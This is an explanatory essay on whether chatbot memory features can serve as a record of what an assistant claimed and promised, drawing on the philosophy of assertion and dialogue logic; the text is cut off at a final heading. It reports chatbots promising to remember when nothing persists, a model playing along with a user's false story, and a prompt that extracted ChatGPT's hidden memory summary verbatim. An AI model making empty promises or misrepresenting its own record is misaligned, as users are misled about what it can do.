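# Chatbot memory as a record of what the chatbot has said and promised

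## What it means to hold a chatbot to something it said earlier

Chatbot memory refers to features that carry information from one conversation with an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, into later ones. ChatGPT has had these features since 2024 and Claude since 2025. Their everyday use is to save people from repeating themselves. For example, someone who has said she is vegetarian doesn't need to say so again before asking for a recipe. But they might also serve as a record of what the assistant itself has claimed and promised.

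A student asks a chatbot on Monday when applications for a scholarship close, and it answers 15 March. By Friday a friend has mentioned 1 March, so she opens a new conversation to hold the chatbot to its answer: it should either give its grounds for the date or take the date back. If she said to a human adviser, "You told me on Monday that it was the fifteenth", he would remember, check his notes, or admit that he had forgotten. She can type the same sentence to the chatbot, but what it achieves depends on what text the chatbot receives on Friday and on what holding someone to a statement involves.

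### Why Monday's answer is missing on Friday

A session is one conversation with a chatbot, from its first message until the user starts a new one. The student's two conversations are two sessions. If she had reopened Monday's conversation and continued it, she would still have been in the first session.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls such models "memory-less functions". On each call, the model has only its weights and the input to work from, and it keeps nothing for the next call.

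This holds even within a single session. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that developers normally send the full history with every new message. When the student asks a follow-up question on Monday, the software around the model sends the whole exchange again, and the model processes its own earlier reply as part of the input. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. But OpenAI still bills the earlier text as input each time, and Anthropic deletes its stored threads within an hour of their last use.

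Anthropic points out that earlier turns marked as the assistant's may not have come from Claude, because a developer can write them. This matters for accountability because the model has no memory of its own to compare them with. If the student pastes Monday's answer into Friday's session, the model can work with it, but it could work just as easily with a copy whose date she had changed.

A model's context window is the text it can draw on for one reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. OpenAI uses the term for the upper limit on that text, which companies measure in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Anthropic's largest windows hold a million tokens, enough for several novels. A larger window does not help the student, because a new session starts with none of the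 old session's text. *CALMem* (2026) observes that even a window of two million tokens provides no memory of yesterday's conversation. A long session can also lose its own beginning, because many systems replace the older turns with a summary when the window fills up. The model then cannot use whatever the summary leaves out unless something brings it back.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that "stateless" means only that the model's weights stay fixed during use, and that a chatbot as a product may keep a great deal. He separates the weights, the current input, and whatever the product stores outside the model, such as logs and user profiles. Monday's answer is not in the weights. A provider might use logged conversations to train a later model, but training compresses its material and loses detail, so it would not preserve a usable record that this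 student was given this date on this day. The answer is also not in the input when she begins to type on Friday. The only place left is the product's outside storage, and stored text has no effect on the model until the product copies it into the input.

*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for the unwanted effects of stored memories, writes the simplest arrangement as a formula. Let M be the set of stored statements m₁, …, mₙ about a user, and q her new message. The assistant builds the prompt

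p = [M ‖ q]

where the double bar means joining one text to the other, and the model then draws its reply from a probability distribution that depends on p. In this arrangement Monday's answer can shape Friday's reply only if one of the stored statements contains it or the student types it into q. Without either, the model may well name 15 March again, because the date was in its training data, say. It would then be answering afresh, and the agreement with Monday would be no sign that anything had carried over.

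People talk to chatbots as if Monday's session were still there. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a user who asked the model to repeat an earlier instruction. The model replied that it retains nothing between interactions and that the user would have to provide the text again. Another user explained that a laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the model seemed to play along, asking whether the user would like to continue. The second reply is worse for someone in the student's position, because the first at least lets her know that the chatbot has no record of what it told her on Monday.

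### What asserting something commits a speaker to

The commitment view of assertion, from the philosophy of language, fits what the student is asking for. On this view, a speaker who asserts something takes on a responsibility that others can later hold the speaker to. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) traces the view to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who modeled assertion on the affidavit. A person who swears before a notary that something is so will face penalties if it is not. Peirce thought that every assertion works like this, though the penalty is usually damage to the speaker's reputation rather than a legal one. John Searle wrote in 1969 that an assertion counts as an undertaking that things are as the speaker says. In Robert Brandom's version, which dates from the 1980s, an asserter permits others to repeat the claim on her authority and commits herself to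 justifying it when challenged.

These versions differ on whether someone who asserts something owes anyone reasons. *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* describes views of Peirce's type as typically committing the speaker to being able to provide them. Shapiro doubts that exposure to a penalty alone creates this commitment. Suppose a detective declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. He has staked something on Smith's guilt, but if asked for evidence he can apparently reply "Just wait and you'll see". An adviser who has stated a deadline as fact cannot reply this way. Shapiro therefore prefers an account like Brandom's, in which the duty to respond is part of what asserting is. Until the speaker takes the assertion back, she must meet appropriate challenges by citing support for it, defusing the challenge, or retracting, and a hearer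 who repeats the claim may pass demands for justification back to her.

Both halves of that account apply to the scholarship. If the student tells a classmate "15 March" and the classmate asks how she knows, she can answer that the assistant said so. This leaves the assistant to justify the date, and her answer is only as good as the assistant's ability to do that. If she goes back to the assistant herself, a good response might cite the scholarship's own web page, show that her friend was looking at last year's rules, or withdraw the date. A speaker who asserts something takes on an assertoric commitment to stand by it, give reasons when challenged, or take it back. A retraction is the speaker's own act of taking it back.

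Such a commitment differs from a belief. Shapiro places it in the norms of a social practice, not in anyone's state of mind. The entry on assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Jennifer Lackey that shows the difference. Stella, a schoolteacher, firmly believes in creationism, but she knows that the scientific evidence favours evolution and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. On a commitment view, she has asserted this even though she doesn't believe it, and a pupil who asks "Is that true?" is entitled to an answer. This view is useful for chatbots because one can ask what Monday's answer would commit its speaker to without first settling whether a language model believes anything.

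A commitment also remains after the speaker forgets it. On Shapiro's account, the effects of an assertion stay in force until the speaker withdraws it, and forgetting is not withdrawing. The adviser who on Friday has forgotten what he said on Monday still has to stand by it or take it back, though he now needs help to do so, which his notes or the student's may provide. By the same reasoning, the fact that a model is stateless cannot show that Monday's answer has lapsed. If there was a commitment on Monday, it still holds on Friday, even though the model has lost access to it.

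How strongly a speaker is committed to a claim depends on how they said it. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* compares a flat statement with a guess. If a speaker says "I guess it's 15 March", a student can ask "What makes you think so?" and expect some answer. If she then asks "But is it true?", the speaker can fairly reply that he doesn't know and was only guessing. A speaker who said "The deadline is 15 March" cannot fairly give that reply.

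Some philosophers define assertion by its consequences for the speaker, while others define it by a rule about when one may assert something, for instance only when one knows it to be true. Under such a rule, Monday's answer would be judged as it stood on Monday. The student's complaint doesn't depend on settling the definition, only on the fact that speakers normally have to answer for what they assert. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, takes this to be plain even if these consequences are not part of what makes an utterance an assertion.

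### How a promise differs

Suppose the assistant had added on Monday, "I'll remind you a week before." That is a promise rather than a report about the world, and it carries a promissory commitment to do the thing promised unless released. Löhr stresses that speakers owe both promises and assertions to somebody in particular. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you can reproach me in a way that a passing stranger cannot. Likewise, if I tell you that the bank opens on Sundays, I owe it to you to be right and to have good grounds for saying so.

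Someone who asserts something owes the truth, and reasons if asked for them, while someone who makes a promise owes an act. An asserter who finds that she was wrong can and should retract on her own initiative. On the ordinary understanding of promising, a promiser cannot cancel her obligation just by announcing a change of mind, because only the person who received the promise can release her from it. Assertions and promises also differ in when a failure can be detected. If a chatbot gives a student the wrong date on Monday, the answer is already wrong, and she could expose the error in the same session. If it promises her a reminder, nobody can say that the promise has failed until the day for the reminder arrives, when she will probably be in another session.

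Chatbots readily promise to remember things. When a user asks them to, "I'll remember" is the natural way to comply. *Empty Commitments* (2026) found a promise in 80.2% of responses to such requests, in a set-up where nothing persisted and the chatbots could not keep any promise to remember.

### What being answerable involves

A speaker is answerable for an earlier claim or promise when others may properly challenge her over it and she can defend it, correct it or make good. Marsili's account of assertion helps clarify this idea by dividing the speaker's commitment into two parts. What Marsili calls discursive responsibility is the duty to reply to legitimate challenges, and accountability is exposure to criticism if the claim is false.

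To be held to something it said, a chatbot must first be open to challenge. Brandom counts only a contrary assertion as a challenge, so "My friend says it's 1 March" would qualify but "Are you sure?" would not. Marsili finds this too narrow and also counts questions about whether the claim is true, which is closer to how people talk. Some challenges are out of place because the speaker has already dealt with them. If the assistant showed the student the official notice on Monday and she accepted it, asking "Is that true?" again on Friday, with no new reason for doubt, would be redundant. Somebody has to know what happened in their earlier exchange to tell a redundant challenge from a fair one.

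The speaker must also be able to give reasons that support the claim she made. A model given only Friday's message can construct a case for 15 March, perhaps a sound one, but it cannot report the reasons for Monday's answer. Similarly, an assistant told that it gave the wrong date on Monday can produce a fluent apology without any access to Monday's session, and it might produce the same apology if the student had made the story up. Retracting a claim changes nothing unless the speaker can identify the claim, or at least accept on good evidence that she made it.

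The remaining part is the penalty for a false assertion, which Marsili notes is informal. Other people are permitted, but not obliged, to criticise the speaker, and her reputation as a dependable informant suffers. Retracting the claim does not always undo the damage, since Shapiro adds that a speaker who asserts lightly and retracts whenever someone objects may lose the authority her word once had. This requires listeners to connect Friday's retraction with Monday's claim and with earlier retractions. It is much less clear what could count as a penalty for a chatbot, and Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that language models can assert at all, partly because the people who deal with them cannot sanction them.

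### What a memory store would have to supply

A memory store, meaning whatever an assistant keeps about a user and can give the model in later sessions, seems to supply what is missing. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes current memory features as "retrieval, not retention" because the product saves notes outside the model and feeds them back into the prompt. That alone would not be an obstacle, since an adviser who consults his notes is also retrieving, and the student has no reason to complain as long as the notes are right. If Friday's input contained the line "On Monday the assistant told the user that the scholarship deadline is 15 March," the student's "You told me" would refer to something, and the model would have a claim to defend or withdraw.

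She can get that line only if the store holds the assistant's claims. *PersistBench* defines stored memories as statements of salient information about the user, such as preferences, attributes and past facts. "The user is applying for a scholarship" fits that definition, but it omits the date and who supplied it.

If the line is there, the student still needs some reason to treat it as a record. She needs grounds for thinking that it matches what the assistant told her on Monday and that nobody, including her, has changed it since.

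With Monday's claim in its input, the model might give its reasons for saying 15 March, correct the date, or give a new one without mentioning the old. Even a correction doesn't settle whether the assistant has answered for the claim or has only produced the words that an accountable speaker would use.

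## How memory and past-chat features work in the main assistants

Monday's answer can get into the assistant's input on Friday in three ways without the student typing it in. The assistant can write a short note during Monday's session for use in later ones. The provider's software can review her conversations in the background and keep a running summary. Or the assistant can search her transcripts, the word-for-word text of past conversations, on Friday and retrieve the passage about the scholarship. ChatGPT and Claude have each used all three methods, and their providers have changed the combination over time.

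### Notes written during the conversation

OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT users in February 2024 and dates the launch to April 2024. The first version kept saved memories, which are short, separate entries. ChatGPT wrote one when a user asked it to remember something, and sometimes saved a useful detail without being asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and when the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

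In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described how ChatGPT saved memories. At the start of every conversation, ChatGPT gives the model a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. OpenAI had added a tool named "bio" to these instructions. To save something, the model addressed a message to the tool instead of to the user, and the text then appeared in the model's input in future conversations. In the *PersistBench* formula, these notes would be the stored statements.

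Suppose the student had told ChatGPT on Monday to remember the date. The saved entry might have read "User's scholarship application is due on 15 March", and on Friday it would have been in the model's input before she typed anything. But an entry like that doesn't show that the date came from ChatGPT, and she couldn't have traced it to Monday's conversation because OpenAI did not link saved memories to specific conversations.

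Users could read the whole list in their settings and delete individual entries. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also display a "Memory updated" notice when it changed the list, and that users could open the list from the notice. The notice was useful for someone in the student's position because she could compare the new entry with the answer while she still had the answer in front of her.

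She would have seen it only if ChatGPT had written an entry. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post on the feature's history, saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The company compares using them to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. An ordinary question and answer about a deadline gives no such cue, so in the 2024 version, Monday's answer would probably have been recorded only in the transcript.

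### A summary written in the background

In April 2025 OpenAI added a setting called "Reference chat history", which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, including details that nobody asked it to save. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first. Free users got a lighter version in June, which OpenAI described as short-term continuity across conversations. OpenAI calls the process behind the feature "dreaming". Software runs in the background, learns from many conversations and synthesizes context for future ones. Because this happens outside the session, the student wouldn't have to ask ChatGPT to save anything.

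The drawback is that the stored text is less stable. ChatGPT keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, but details from past chats can change as the system updates what is helpful to remember, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. OpenAI therefore advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to remember. The student could follow that advice only if she knew on Monday that she would want to quote the answer back on Friday.

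Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, shows what this background text looked like. He came across it by accident after giving ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asking for a pelican costume. The picture came back with a "Half Moon Bay" sign he hadn't requested. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. Willison first guessed that ChatGPT was searching his old chats, but he changed his mind after an investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger indicated that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into the input at the start of each new one.

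To get at the summary, Willison used a prompt that another user had shared. It told the model to reproduce, complete and verbatim, all the text under four headings:

- Assistant Response Preferences
- Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights
- Helpful User Insights
- User Interaction Metadata

Most of what came back described Willison in the third person, often with the months in which a subject had come up. One statement called him "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans" and dated the conversations behind this to between June and October 2024. The metadata included his device, the age of his account (237 weeks), his average message length and the share of his conversations with each model. It also classed 30 of his last 121 messages as good "interaction quality" and 9 as bad.

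The passages that Willison published are about him, even where the point of the conversation must have been what ChatGPT told him. One records that he had looked into the carbon footprints of AI use, orchestras and electric vehicles, but includes none of the results. Another records that he often cross-checks information and asks for recalculations, but not which answers he had doubted or whether they turned out to be correct.

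Willison saw this text only as the model repeated it, and a model asked to copy something verbatim may not do so accurately. OpenAI has since confirmed that a background process was synthesizing memory starting in April 2025, and it says that relevant information from past conversations may enter new ones. The more specific claim that a summary went into every new chat is based on Rehberger's work. All of this describes ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, before OpenAI rebuilt the system.

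Anthropic also gave Claude a memory summary, releasing it to Team and Enterprise customers on 11 September 2025 and to Pro and Max users on 23 October, according to Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams*. Claude drew the summary from a user's chats outside projects (folders for related work), updated it every 24 hours, and used it as context in every new conversation outside a project. Users could read and edit the summary in their settings. Enterprise plans still use this version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

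Because updates were daily, the summary might not yet have covered Monday morning's conversation if the student had come back that evening. By Friday Claude would have updated it several times, and the important question was whether the summary included the date.

### Searching old transcripts

With chat search, the assistant looks through past transcripts during the new session instead of relying on text prepared in advance. Anthropic introduced this feature for Claude's Max, Team and Enterprise plans in August 2025, before Claude had a memory summary. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* emphasised that Claude would consult old conversations only when a user asked. The article contrasted this with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which could also recall past conversations. Google had also tested using people's search history.

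All of Claude's paid plans now include chat search. If the student types "What did we discuss about the scholarship deadline?", the model issues a tool call, which is a request to software outside the model. The software finds passages in her past conversations that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The student can see the tool call in the conversation, and when Claude refers to an earlier chat, Anthropic adds a citation that links to it.

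This is the most promising method for her purposes. A transcript contains both her messages and Claude's, so Monday's answer doesn't have to be saved in a note or summary first. She also doesn't have to trust Claude's account of what it said, because she can open the cited conversation and read it.

However, a search helps only if Claude runs one and it finds the right passage. "You told me on Monday that it was the fifteenth" is almost a request for a search, but "When do applications close?" doesn't mention an earlier conversation. If Claude then names 15 March again without making a tool call, she can at least tell that it didn't look up Monday's conversation.

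ChatGPT gained a similar feature in January 2026. TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* reported that Plus and Pro subscribers could ask about a chat from a year earlier and click "Sources" to open the exact conversation. Its example was a chili sauce recipe the user had once requested. This is closer to the student's case than a pelican or a toddler's favourite animal, because ChatGPT supplied the recipe. TechRadar said only that there was "a good chance" of finding it.

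ChatGPT, too, looks back for relevant context only when that is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

### ChatGPT since June 2026

On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a rebuilt version of dreaming, its background memory process, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. Until then dreaming had only supplemented the list of saved memories, and OpenAI concedes that it had never been good enough to work as a memory system on its own. In the new version ChatGPT updates its memories automatically. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the change is meant to fix stale or contradictory entries, and Plus and Pro users get twice the previous capacity. Users can switch back to the older list where that option is available.

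The new system can draw on more than conversations. Depending on the user's plan and region, its material may include:

- past chats and saved memories
- custom instructions, which are directions that the user writes for ChatGPT to follow
- files that the user keeps in ChatGPT
- content from connected apps, such as Gmail

ChatGPT selects from its memory what seems relevant to the current message. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy so that automatic flash control will work with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general shopping list, while with memory it names the user's camera, underwater housing and two flash models, and recommends a compatible part. The second answer is much more useful, and it visibly carries over details of the user's equipment and habits from earlier conversations. The demonstration doesn't involve any advice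 that ChatGPT had given before.

OpenAI gives users two main ways to check what the system has kept or used. One is a memory summary page in the settings, which they can read and correct. The page summarizes memories that Dreaming has already synthesized from the chats. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So the student can't conclude that ChatGPT has lost 15 March just because the date isn't on the page. Even if the date is there, the page doesn't show her the text that the model will receive on Friday.

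The other is the Sources panel, which may appear below a response when ChatGPT has used personal context. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that OpenAI had released the panel alongside its GPT-5.5 Instant model and designed the summary page, which gives an overview of what ChatGPT knows, to complement it. The panel can list the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to that response, and the user may be able to open the item.

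If Monday's chat appears in the Sources panel on Friday, the student can go directly to what ChatGPT told her, which a saved memory in 2024 did not allow. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, so Monday's chat may have influenced the answer even if the panel doesn't list it. OpenAI also leaves the panel out of shared links, so if she sends Friday's conversation to her friend, the friend will see ChatGPT's answer but not the list of sources.

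OpenAI acknowledges the more basic limitation that memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". This is reasonable for personalization, because someone whose taste in hotels has been forgotten can mention it again in a few words. A scholarship deadline is also the kind of detail that a general picture of a user can omit, but here it is the whole content of the claim.

### Claude's topic files

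Anthropic did nearly the opposite in the summer of 2026, when it replaced Claude's daily summary, for most users, with a set of short files, each on one topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude now adds topics during the conversation instead of summarizing it afterwards. Users of the old version had until 9 September to export its contents. Claude Cowork, a product for handing over longer tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud, but not when it runs on the user's own computer.

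This resembles ChatGPT's original list, with separate entries that a user can open one at a time. It depends less on explicit requests, though users can still tell Claude to remember something. In Anthropic's example, someone mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts with the new date. The student wouldn't have to wait for a daily update, and she could look under "Topics" in her settings on Monday to see whether the scholarship was there. Anthropic describes that list as everything Claude remembers, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes about its summary page.

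But in Anthropic's example the user supplies the date. The help page's examples of what Claude remembers also focus on the user: her role and projects, the people and places in her life, how she likes to communicate, her technical preferences and her ongoing work. These are only examples, and a file on the student's applications could well contain "deadline 15 March", but none of them suggests that the file would also record that the date came from Claude.

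The subject of a conversation can also keep it out of the store. By default, Claude doesn't save anything about health, ethnicity, religion, politics or similar matters. Users can choose to let it save these, and Claude then displays a notice each time it does. It never saves immigration status, even on request. If the student had asked whether her visa allowed her to apply and Claude had said yes, Claude could not have saved the part about her visa in a topic file.

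Topic files and chat search remain separate features. Memory is on by default for free accounts, but chat search requires a paid plan. On a free account, Claude can therefore start Friday's session with a note about the scholarship but be unable to retrieve Monday's exchange. The student would have to find the old conversation herself and paste in the relevant part.

### Where the features stop

Both companies let users keep conversations separate. Claude has a separate memory for each project, and a search started in a project covers only that project. If the student asked her question on Monday in a project for university applications, Claude would not find the answer by searching from an ordinary chat on Friday. ChatGPT has a similar option, project-only memory, and since August 2026 users have been able to switch most existing projects to it or back. OpenAI says the change may take a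 few hours to take effect.

Other conversations never feed the memory store. Claude's incognito chats stay out of both memory and chat search. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but since late August 2026 a user can choose, when starting one, to let it use existing memories. If the user later saves the temporary chat, it becomes a regular one and ChatGPT may use it in future responses. Locked chats, introduced in October 2026 and protected by a PIN, can use regular memory, but messages sent while a chat is locked don't influence other conversations.

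None of these features would deliver the reminder that the assistant promised on Monday. The assistant can use a saved memory or a summary only once a session begins, and the student may not open one a week before the deadline. ChatGPT handles reminders through scheduled tasks, which run at a set time whether or not she is using it. In June 2026 OpenAI added a page that shows each active task and its next run time. Free users have been able to create up to three tasks since August.

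So when ChatGPT says "I'll remind you a week before", a reminder is scheduled if it also created a task, and the student can check the page to see whether it did. The reminder still isn't certain, since OpenAI says that tasks may pause automatically if the user leaves them unattended for a while.

The table compares the main versions of both products up to October 2026.

| Product and version | Form of storage | Automatic or requested | Link back to the source chat | What users can inspect |
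|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories (from 2024; now the older option) | Separate short entries | Both, but dependent on strong cues | None at launch | The full list of entries |
| ChatGPT, chat-history reference (from April 2025) | Background synthesis of many chats | Automatic | Added in January 2026 for Plus and Pro | At first, mainly what ChatGPT reported when asked |
| ChatGPT, rebuilt dreaming (from June 2026) | Continually updated synthesis, with saved memories still available | Automatic; users can add or correct information | Through Sources, which may be incomplete | A summary page that omits some details, and Sources for individual responses |
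| Claude, chat search (from August 2025) | Past transcripts | At first only when the user asked; users can still prompt it | Citations to the original chats | The tool call and the cited chats |
| Claude, memory summary (from September 2025; now Enterprise only) | One summary, updated every 24 hours, plus one for each project | Automatic; users can also add to it | Citations when Claude refers to past chats | The summary text |
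| Claude, topic files (from summer 2026) | Short files, one for each topic | Both; Claude writes them during the chat | Citations when Claude refers to past chats | All topic files |

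## What a record of commitments has to do

A chatbot's memory can spare users a lot of repetition even if it omits everything the chatbot has claimed. Judging it as a record of claims and promises therefore takes a different standard. Logicians who study arguments provide part of that standard, because they needed a way to track what each side in a debate has said and not yet taken back. Records managers, who look after the files of companies and public bodies, provide another part, because they have to decide which documents can serve as evidence.

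### Hamblin's commitment store

Some arguments are bad because of how people treat earlier statements, as when a debater assumes what her opponent disputes. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a family of dialogue games with fixed rules to analyse such faults. Each player has a commitment store, a public list of the statements that the player currently has to stand by. A chatbot's memory store, by contrast, may contain anything useful about the user.

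Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, explains Hamblin's main example, the Why-Because System with Questions. Two players take turns, and a move can add statements to the mover's list of commitments or remove them. A player becomes committed to a statement by making it, by agreeing when the other player makes it, or by accepting statements from which it clearly follows. The player doesn't have to believe it. In a 1993 article, Walton compares Hamblin's list to a persona that others reconstruct from what a person has said. The list doesn't have to be consistent. A player who has asserted both A and not-A keeps both until the opponent says "Resolve A", and then has to withdraw one.

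The most important move is "Why A?", with which one player asks the other for an argument. Under Hamblin's rule, the other player must assert A again, say "No commitment A", or offer a statement B together with "if B, then A". This rule is looser than the usual duty to defend a challenged claim or take it back. Walton notes that Brandom exempts claims like "I have ten fingers" from that duty, but a claim about a scholarship deadline is not that obvious.

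Suppose the student had already heard about 1 March when she asked her question on Monday. Let E be the claim that applications close on the earlier date, 1 March, and L the claim that they close on the later one, 15 March. A four-move dialogue in a simplified version of Hamblin's system might change the two lists like this:

| Move | What happens | Assistant's list afterwards | Student's list afterwards |
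|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student asserts E | Empty | E |
| 2 | The assistant asserts L | L | E |
| 3 | The student asks "Why L?" | L | E |
| 4 | The assistant says "No commitment L" | Empty | E |

The student challenges L at move 3, but her challenge doesn't remove it from the assistant's list. Only the assistant can remove items from that list, and it removes L at move 4. If it had instead replied that the scholarship's web page gives 15 March and that the page is right, its list would have grown. E stays on the student's list throughout, and the assistant may ask her to justify E at its next turn.

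After move 4, someone who saw only the lists could not tell that the assistant had ever named 15 March. The system for debating scientific risks in *Risk Agoras* (2013) also deletes an entry when a participant retracts the claim. A commitment store therefore shows each participant's current commitments but not how they changed. If the student had passed the date to a classmate between moves 2 and 4, she would need a record that included those changes.

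Hamblin had the materials for a record of commitments in a 1971 paper, which treated a dialogue as a numbered sequence of moves, each pairing a participant with a type of utterance. Walton likewise describes an assertion by the party who made it, its proposition, and the move at which it was made. Anyone who has the full sequence, including what the players said, can work out the current lists of commitments, but nobody can recover the sequence from the lists.

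### When a speaker may take something back

Hamblin's players can retract statements as often as they like. Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) examines when speakers must keep their commitments and when they may withdraw them. Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) summarises and extends their answer. If nobody ever retracted anything, no discussion could end in agreement. But unlimited retraction would let someone admit a premise, wait until the other side had built an argument on it, and then withdraw it.

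One remedy is to discourage retraction slightly by making the speaker give up related statements too. Suppose the assistant defends the date 15 March with two linked reasons, that the scholarship's page gives this date and that the page is up to date. The student challenges the second reason, and the assistant withdraws it. Under Walton and Krabbe's rule, the assistant loses the first reason too, because it supported the date only in combination with the second. The date stays on the list, and the student can ask for new grounds. If she kept attacking the abandoned reason, Krabbe would call this a straw man. He also thinks that a speaker who retracts an assertion need not explain why, at least within the same discussion. So the student can expect the assistant to withdraw a date it can't defend, but not necessarily to explain the mistake.

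A record of commitments also has to distinguish assertions from concessions. On Krabbe's definition, a speaker has to defend an assertion if challenged, while a concession only lets the other side use the point in argument. In one of his examples, Peter asks Olga whether she would agree that the almanac is right. She says yes, and he then asks her why she thinks so. This is unfair, because she accepted the point only for the sake of his argument. An assistant is in Olga's position when a user writes "Let's say the deadline is the fifteenth" and asks for a study plan. It may put 15 March in the plan without vouching for the date. A record that contained only "15 March" would not distinguish this concession from Monday's flat answer.

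A record also has to keep hedges, because a guess commits a speaker to less than a plain statement does. In *Risk Agoras*, each entry is a pair (θ, d), where θ is the claim and d is its modality, a label for how strongly the participant puts it forward. "Probably 15 March" and "15 March" would then be different entries, and retracting either would remove the claim together with its label.

Krabbe separates quarrels over what a speaker said ("You said so yourself!") from the problem of whether the speaker may retract it. The second problem remains even if a device registers every commitment correctly. A record can show the student that the assistant named 15 March on Monday, but she needs a rule about retraction to know whether the assistant may simply drop the date on Friday.

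Promises need different rules, because a promiser can't free himself by changing his mind. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) describes how programmers can model commitments between parties using five basic operations: create, release, cancel, delegate and assign. Delegation passes the duty to somebody else, and assignment passes on the benefit. In its example of a protocol for scheduling appointments, Alessia and Bianca become committed to each other to turn up at a chosen time. If Alessia stays away, it matters whether Bianca released her or she cancelled on her own, and a list from which the appointment has been deleted can't show which happened.

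A chatbot's commitments may need to last across sessions, a difficulty that doesn't arise in a game played in one sitting. Krabbe calls commitments "light-side" if the speaker openly takes them on within a dialogue, and "dark-side" if others can only infer them from the speaker's background or behaviour, including things said outside the dialogue. If each session is a separate dialogue, an answer the assistant gave on Monday is only a dark-side commitment on Friday. To hold the assistant to that answer, the record must carry it from one dialogue into the next. Krabbe mentions a possible rule under which a speaker can't retract a dark-side commitment within the dialogue that brings it to light. That rule might suit a deep conviction, but it would be a poor one for a wrong date, which the assistant ought to withdraw as soon as someone points it out.

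### Conversations without an official scorekeeper

In Hamblin's games, everybody can consult the same two lists. Ordinary conversation has no such lists, and philosophers have disagreed about what takes their place. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) compared a conversation with a baseball game. He uses "score" broadly, to include the inning, strikes and outs as well as the runs. What a player may do next depends on the score, and the score changes according to rules. Similarly, what someone can acceptably say depends on what the people in the conversation already take for granted, and each remark may change that.

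Lewis points out that conversation differs greatly from baseball, because speakers often get the assumption they need just by relying on it. If someone says all Fred's children are asleep, the others start to assume that Fred has children, unless one of them objects. Lewis calls this accommodation. In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after only three balls does not turn them into the four he needed.

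Accommodation makes conversation easier, but it is dangerous in a record. On Friday the student might say, "Since you told me the deadline was the fifteenth, I haven't started yet." If the assistant goes along with this, both will take for granted that it gave her that date, whether or not it did. A record of Monday's session should work like the baseball score, because nothing anyone says on Friday can change what the assistant said on Monday.

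Lewis also asks what determines the score. On one analysis, the rules and the history of play do. On another, the score is by definition whatever a certain scoreboard shows, whether that scoreboard is the lights in the stadium or the count in the umpire's head. What that scoreboard shows can't be wrong, although someone may be to blame for how it came to show it. Lewis thinks either analysis could work for baseball. For conversation, he suggests a compromise in which the score is whatever people's mental scoreboards show, and a mental scoreboard is whatever mental representation best tracks the conversation in the way the rules require.

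In Brandom's version, set out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), each participant keeps their own record instead of sharing a scoreboard. The record covers what everyone in the conversation, including the record keeper, is committed to and entitled to claim. Two people's records may differ, and neither is official. On Friday the student still has her own record, in her head or in her notes, but the assistant has one only if the product puts the relevant text into its input. Even then, on Brandom's account, it would be one party's record, and the student would be free to dispute it.

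A record can also include what an assertion told people without including who made it. Antonsen (2018) argues in *Scorekeeping* that one model of the conversational score can include both effects of an assertion. The speaker proposes to add information to the common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation accepts, and also undertakes a commitment. The note "Scholarship deadline: 15 March" preserves the information but not the commitment. With only this note in its input, the assistant might ask the student on Friday, "What makes you think it's the fifteenth?", and she would have to defend a date the assistant gave her.

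Walton's paper has an example of someone trying to shift the burden of proof in this way. Alfred accuses Bob of stealing Kathy's garden rake, and Dana asks for proof. Alfred says Mary saw Bob take it, and Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Instead of defending his witness, Alfred asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake. Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale, but some people would still call Alfred's move improper. To decide whether it was, we have to know what Alfred and Dana each asserted.

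### Making, proving and guiding

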